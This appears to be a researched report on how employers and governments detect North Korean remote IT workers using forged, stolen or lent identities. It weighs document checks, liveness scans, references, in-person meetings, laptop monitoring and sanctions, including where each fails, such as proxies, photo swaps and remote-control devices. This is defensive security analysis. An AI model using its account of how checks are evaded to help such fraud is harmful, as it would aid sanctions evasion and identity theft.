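Inspecting documents can catch a forgery, but often only if somebody compares several applicants. Huntress' *Insights into Suspected DPRK Workers* describes five people whom the security company identified in 2026 as likely North Korean workers. All five already had jobs. Three worked for the same Australian organisation and claimed to be Chinese. Two of these three each had an identity card, a passport and an electricity bill that looked fine at first glance. Huntress compared the two sets and found that the passports had issue dates one day apart and had been photographed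 within eight minutes of each other on the same model of phone. Both people also seemed to have used a picture of the back of the same identity card, with the same damage. A careful reader could have spotted the forged electricity bills without comparing them, because they contained misspellings and links to a power company in Arizona.

Another of the five, who seemed to work in sales or marketing, had documents whose identification numbers were all valid, but somebody had replaced the photograph. The name, date of birth and location matched those of a person whose police mugshot was online, and the mugshot showed a different face. A simple web search for the name could have exposed the swap, but a search of official records would not have, even if it had turned up the arrest.

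Many employers now use a live face scan, often called a liveness check. The applicant looks into a phone camera, and software tests whether a real person is there and compares the face with the picture on the document. To catch an applicant who has put their own face on a stolen identity, the employer needs a photograph that the applicant could not have altered. Most modern passports have one on a chip, digitally signed by the issuing government. A match with that picture shows that the passport is genuine and belongs to the person in front of the camera. But a facilitator using their own passport would also pass, and could then hand the job to somebody else.

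### References and public traces

The FBI recommends checking past jobs and degrees directly with the employers and universities. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Welling, Shaheen and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the law firm Holland & Knight, advises finding the referee's contact details independently, since a number on a CV may lead to an accomplice. These checks should expose an invented career. Exposing a career stolen from a real person would require a former manager to join a short video call and say whether the applicant was the person they remembered, which is a lot to ask of a referee.

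Searching for public traces of an applicant has caught some false candidates before they were hired. Fraud investigators at Nisos combined such a search with targeted interview questions to check a supposed Florida-based AI architect, who led them to a North Korean cell in June 2025. Underhill (2026), in *New North Korean AI Hiring Scheme Targets US Companies*, reports that the investigators found several CVs under the same name with conflicting details. The candidate claimed more than ten years' experience but had no public portfolio, struggled with unexpected questions, and left abruptly when asked to show earlier work.

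According to Fortune (2025), the cryptocurrency exchange Kraken confirmed its suspicions about an applicant called Steven Smith by finding his email address on a list of suspected members of a hacking group. Shared lists like this place no burden on honest applicants, but they catch only people who reuse an address. Welling and colleagues suggest that companies also keep their own records, because dismissed workers may reapply under new names with a CV that reflects what they learned on the job. A repeated bank account or delivery address could reveal who they are.

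Both Nisos and Kraken had security staff who knew what to look for. Their successes show that these methods can work, but not how often an ordinary recruiter would catch the same applicant.

### Meeting in person

*Face-to-face interviews urged amid threat of North Korean posers* (Tilo, 2026) reports that New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre now advises employers to consider interviewing people face to face and having new staff collect their equipment themselves. In July 2026 the United States and ten allied countries gave similar advice, aimed mainly at online job platforms, in the FBI's *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers* (2026). Candidates can't use a face filter or a chatbot on a second screen when they are in the same room as the interviewer. But the alert also warns that North Korean IT workers increasingly use proxies who take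 part in interviews and "even establish in-person contact".

In November 2025 the Justice Department announced that Audricus Phagnasay, Jason Salazar and Alexander Travis had pleaded guilty in a Georgia case. Between 2019 and 2022 they had lent their identities to workers overseas, and Salazar and Travis had also turned up for drug tests on the workers' behalf. An employer who insisted on meeting either of those two would have met a real American with genuine papers.

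The three men received at least $59,000 between them for their help, less than 5% of the $1.28 million that the employers paid in wages. Nearly all of the $59,000 went to Travis, who was a serving soldier at the time.

One person may pass the interview and another do the job, so the FBI advises employers to keep images from early meetings and compare them with later ones. A San Francisco start-up that hired a suspected North Korean could not do this because it hadn't recorded its interviews. The comparison could also fail if a deepfake reproduced the face of the proxy who passed the interview on later calls. Further meetings at irregular intervals would be safer and would make the proxy's job much more demanding.

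None of this helps against a spy who applies under their own name, as Kim Philby did, or a local member of a criminal group who uses AI only to look like a better engineer. Both pass every check in the table, because identity documents don't show who a person is really working for.

### Where the laptop goes

The FBI advises employers to send a laptop only to the address on the employee's identity documents, ask for more evidence if the employee wants it sent elsewhere, and give no access to any system until the background check is complete. KnowBe4 has a stricter rule that new staff must show photo ID to collect the laptop. Either rule would make it harder for a worker with a stolen identity to get the laptop, but a facilitator who had lent their own identity could comply with both and then plug in the laptop for somebody else to use.

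Huntress reconstructed what happened to one such laptop at a financial services firm. An IT contractor set it up on 24 July 2026, and it seems to have reached its destination by 27 July. On 31 July it was connected to a travel router for hours, possibly while somebody moved it again, and then joined a home network. A little over four hours later, somebody attached a device that lets a person control a computer remotely as if they were sitting at it. The employee was also reluctant to appear on camera and refused to show the room they were in.

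Software that watched for such devices from the first day could have raised an alarm at once, but Huntress installed its software only about a week later, after another security company had warned the employer. Huntress then searched other customers' computers for the same kind of equipment and found the sales employee with the altered documents, who had been in the job for 13 days. This is a rare example of monitoring that found a false hire whom nobody suspected. Some technicians use the same equipment for ordinary work, and Huntress doesn't say how many honest people the search turned up.

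Location and working hours are weaker evidence. The three workers in Australia hid their locations behind commercial services, which many honest people also use. Less than half of their activity fell within expected business hours. It peaked at 9 am North Korean time, but that is also during working hours in Australia and China, so the peak alone proves little. Huntress concludes that few single indicators prove a North Korean connection, and that investigators need to combine several.

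Monitoring also works only after the person has a login, which is another reason to limit what new staff can access. This kind of monitoring can't detect an insider who works at their own desk in the right city.

### Stricter measures for research staff

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe how an AI developer would have to change its treatment of staff as it prepared for stronger attackers. At level 3, which is meant to stop criminal syndicates and ordinary insiders, a commercial or government service screens new hires for sensitive roles. After that, the company makes random checks of people's workspaces, devices and handling of sensitive material. It also runs software that flags departures from each person's normal working behaviour.

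Random checks would be difficult for anyone whose laptop sits in a stranger's house. Software that monitors behaviour is probably better at catching employees who turn against the company later than insiders who were planted from the start. Linwei Ding had worked at Google for three years before he began taking documents, so there was a long record of innocent behaviour to compare with. If a planted insider copies a little from the first week, copying becomes part of the record against which their later behaviour is compared.

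At level 4, staff can access secret methods remotely only from a few approved offices, so a laptop farm would be useless for that work. Staff with access to the most sensitive methods must report relationships that could expose them to pressure. People in powerful positions must take holidays and rotate their duties, so that the colleagues who take over may notice something odd. A security team compares records of building entry, travel and communications. The company may also give different teams slightly different versions of a secret, so that it can trace a leaked copy to its source.

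Level 5 restricts particular methods to people with security clearance from a single country, such as the United States, and ends remote work on secret methods. A government investigation that includes interviews with former neighbours and colleagues should expose most fabricated identities, but it is much less likely to expose a person with a real and unremarkable past. Polygraphs can fail too, as when Marcus Klingberg passed one while spying for the Soviet Union.

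An American company could not simply adopt the level 5 rule by itself. Welling and colleagues warn employers against accepting only US citizens without a legal basis, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say clearance might require the government's help. The rule would also shut out foreign researchers, on whom AI developers rely heavily. For most companies, level 3 screening is the realistic option for now. It would make a fabricated identity harder to use in a research job, but may not cover a contractor who builds web pages.

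### Asking applicants to insult Kim Jong Un

Some recruiters ask applicants to say something rude about North Korea's leader, because they think a North Korean would be too frightened or too loyal to do it. Harrison Leggio, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency start-up g8keep, told Fortune (2025) that he began doing this as a joke but that it seemed "foolproof". He asks by message before arranging a call, and said that suspected North Koreans usually panic and block him.

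In August 2025 a researcher who goes by SttyK told a security conference that asking applicants to insult Kim no longer worked, because the North Korean workers had noticed the trick. Gerut also interviewed Hyun-Seung Lee, a defector who had known some of the workers. Lee thought the test might still expose some of them, since he still reacted emotionally to such insults ten years after leaving. A recording that spread online in 2026 supports Lee's view. Financial News (2026) describes an applicant who answered technical questions easily, then fell silent when the interviewer asked him to call Kim an idiot. The person who posted the recording had never seen a North Korean operative say the insult, but did not expect the test to work forever.

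These accounts can't show how many North Koreans pass the test, because an operative who insulted Kim without hesitation would look like an ordinary applicant. Willingness to insult him is therefore very weak evidence that an applicant is genuine, though a refusal is real evidence against them. Iranian proxies and people working for criminal gangs or other governments have no reason to hesitate.

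An honest applicant may also refuse. Some people have relatives in North Korea, and others don't want to discuss politics with a possible employer. If a company asks the question at all, it should ask every applicant for the role and treat a refusal as a reason to check the person's identity more carefully, not to reject them.

### What the checks cost honest applicants

*Human resources doesn't need to be the CIA* (2026), an opinion article in The Irish Times, calls the new checks a "depressing consequence" of an AI arms race in recruitment. Tilo points out that meeting everybody in person can't be a blanket solution for remote jobs, and a company that required it for first interviews would lose good applicants who live far away or care for somebody at home. But the company needs to meet only the person it intends to hire, and a paid trip before the first day is a small expense for an engineer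 on a six-figure salary.

Leaked biometric data is a more lasting problem, because people can't change their face or fingerprints as they would a password. KnowBe4's chief executive has suggested taking applicants' fingerprints, but a print identifies someone only if there is an earlier record to compare it with, and many honest people don't have one. Asking for scans and identity documents early in the process may even help the fraud. A former North Korean IT worker told Gerut that he used to pose as an employer and steal the identities of developers who replied. This kind of theft gets easier as people become used to sending documents to recruiters they have never met.

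The most serious drawback is suspicion of people who look or sound East Asian. Gerut puts the number of US tech and IT employees at 6 million, and quotes an estimate by Roger Grimes of KnowBe4 that there are 1,000 to 10,000 fake employees worldwide. If a fifth of the US employees were of Asian origin, that would be 1.2 million people. Fewer than one in 100 of them would be a false hire, even using the highest estimate and assuming that every fake employee worked in the United States. The share among applicants is probably higher because fake workers apply so often. But ethnicity would still be a poor test, since it would miss every Iranian interviewee and every American who lends their identity.

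Welling and colleagues explain that US federal law forbids employment decisions based on race or national origin, and that employers may not demand more documents than the official right-to-work check requires. They recommend applying the same checks to everybody in similar roles and relying on objective warning signs, such as identity details that don't match or an unexplained change of delivery address.

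The same checks can be harder for some people to pass than others. A recent immigrant may have foreign degrees that take weeks to verify. The FBI also suggests asking people about the town where they live, and a recent immigrant may know little about a town they have just moved to. Employers can reduce the harm by letting people explain discrepancies, but they also have reason not to be too forgiving, because Grimes says recruiters have dismissed real warning signs as cultural differences.

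### Prosecutions, sanctions and banned accounts

Governments and AI companies also try to make the scheme harder to run. Governments mostly prosecute facilitators, whose penalties can be far out of proportion to their earnings. Christina Chapman made about $177,000 from her laptop farm and received eight and a half years in prison. Such sentences should deter people who understand what they are joining, but they will do less to deter somebody who thinks they are earning $200 a week as the American face of a Japanese developer's business, one of the pitches Gerut describes.

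No good measure exists of how many placements the arrests have prevented. Their clearest effect has been to spread the scheme out. Facilitators now keep fewer laptops in each home, and an executive at the security company CrowdStrike told Gerut that laptop farms had appeared from Western Europe to Romania and Poland. This probably raises the scheme's costs, because it needs more helpers. But the workers are mostly out of reach. An FBI spokesman said that China and Russia knew about them and were not enforcing sanctions against them.

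Sanctions have a similar weakness. The US Treasury sanctioned a North Korean company called Alis in 2024, but this evidently did not put it out of business. In October 2026, Greig reports, the Treasury sanctioned a senior Alis employee who it said led a delegation of IT workers in Russia and had transferred at least $500,000 to North Korea.

Sanctions may do more to change employers' behaviour. Welling and colleagues note that a company can face penalties for paying a North Korean even if it did not know who the worker was. This gives companies a strong reason to check new staff, but it may also discourage them from admitting a mistake, which would deprive other employers of a warning.

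Sanctions on North Korea would not affect a private criminal group, but prosecution should deter such a group more than it deters the North Korean government, because the group's leaders are easier to arrest.

The effect of banning accounts is the least certain. OpenAI announced bans in February and June 2025, and Anthropic did so that August, but neither said how many of the workers came back or lost their jobs. The bans did not end the workers' use of AI, since Microsoft found them using it for most of their writing in March 2026. At best, a ban briefly interrupts somebody who depends on a chatbot to do their job. The information in the account may be more useful than the ban, because if the worker has pasted in a colleague's message or the employer's code, the AI company may be able to identify the employer and warn them.
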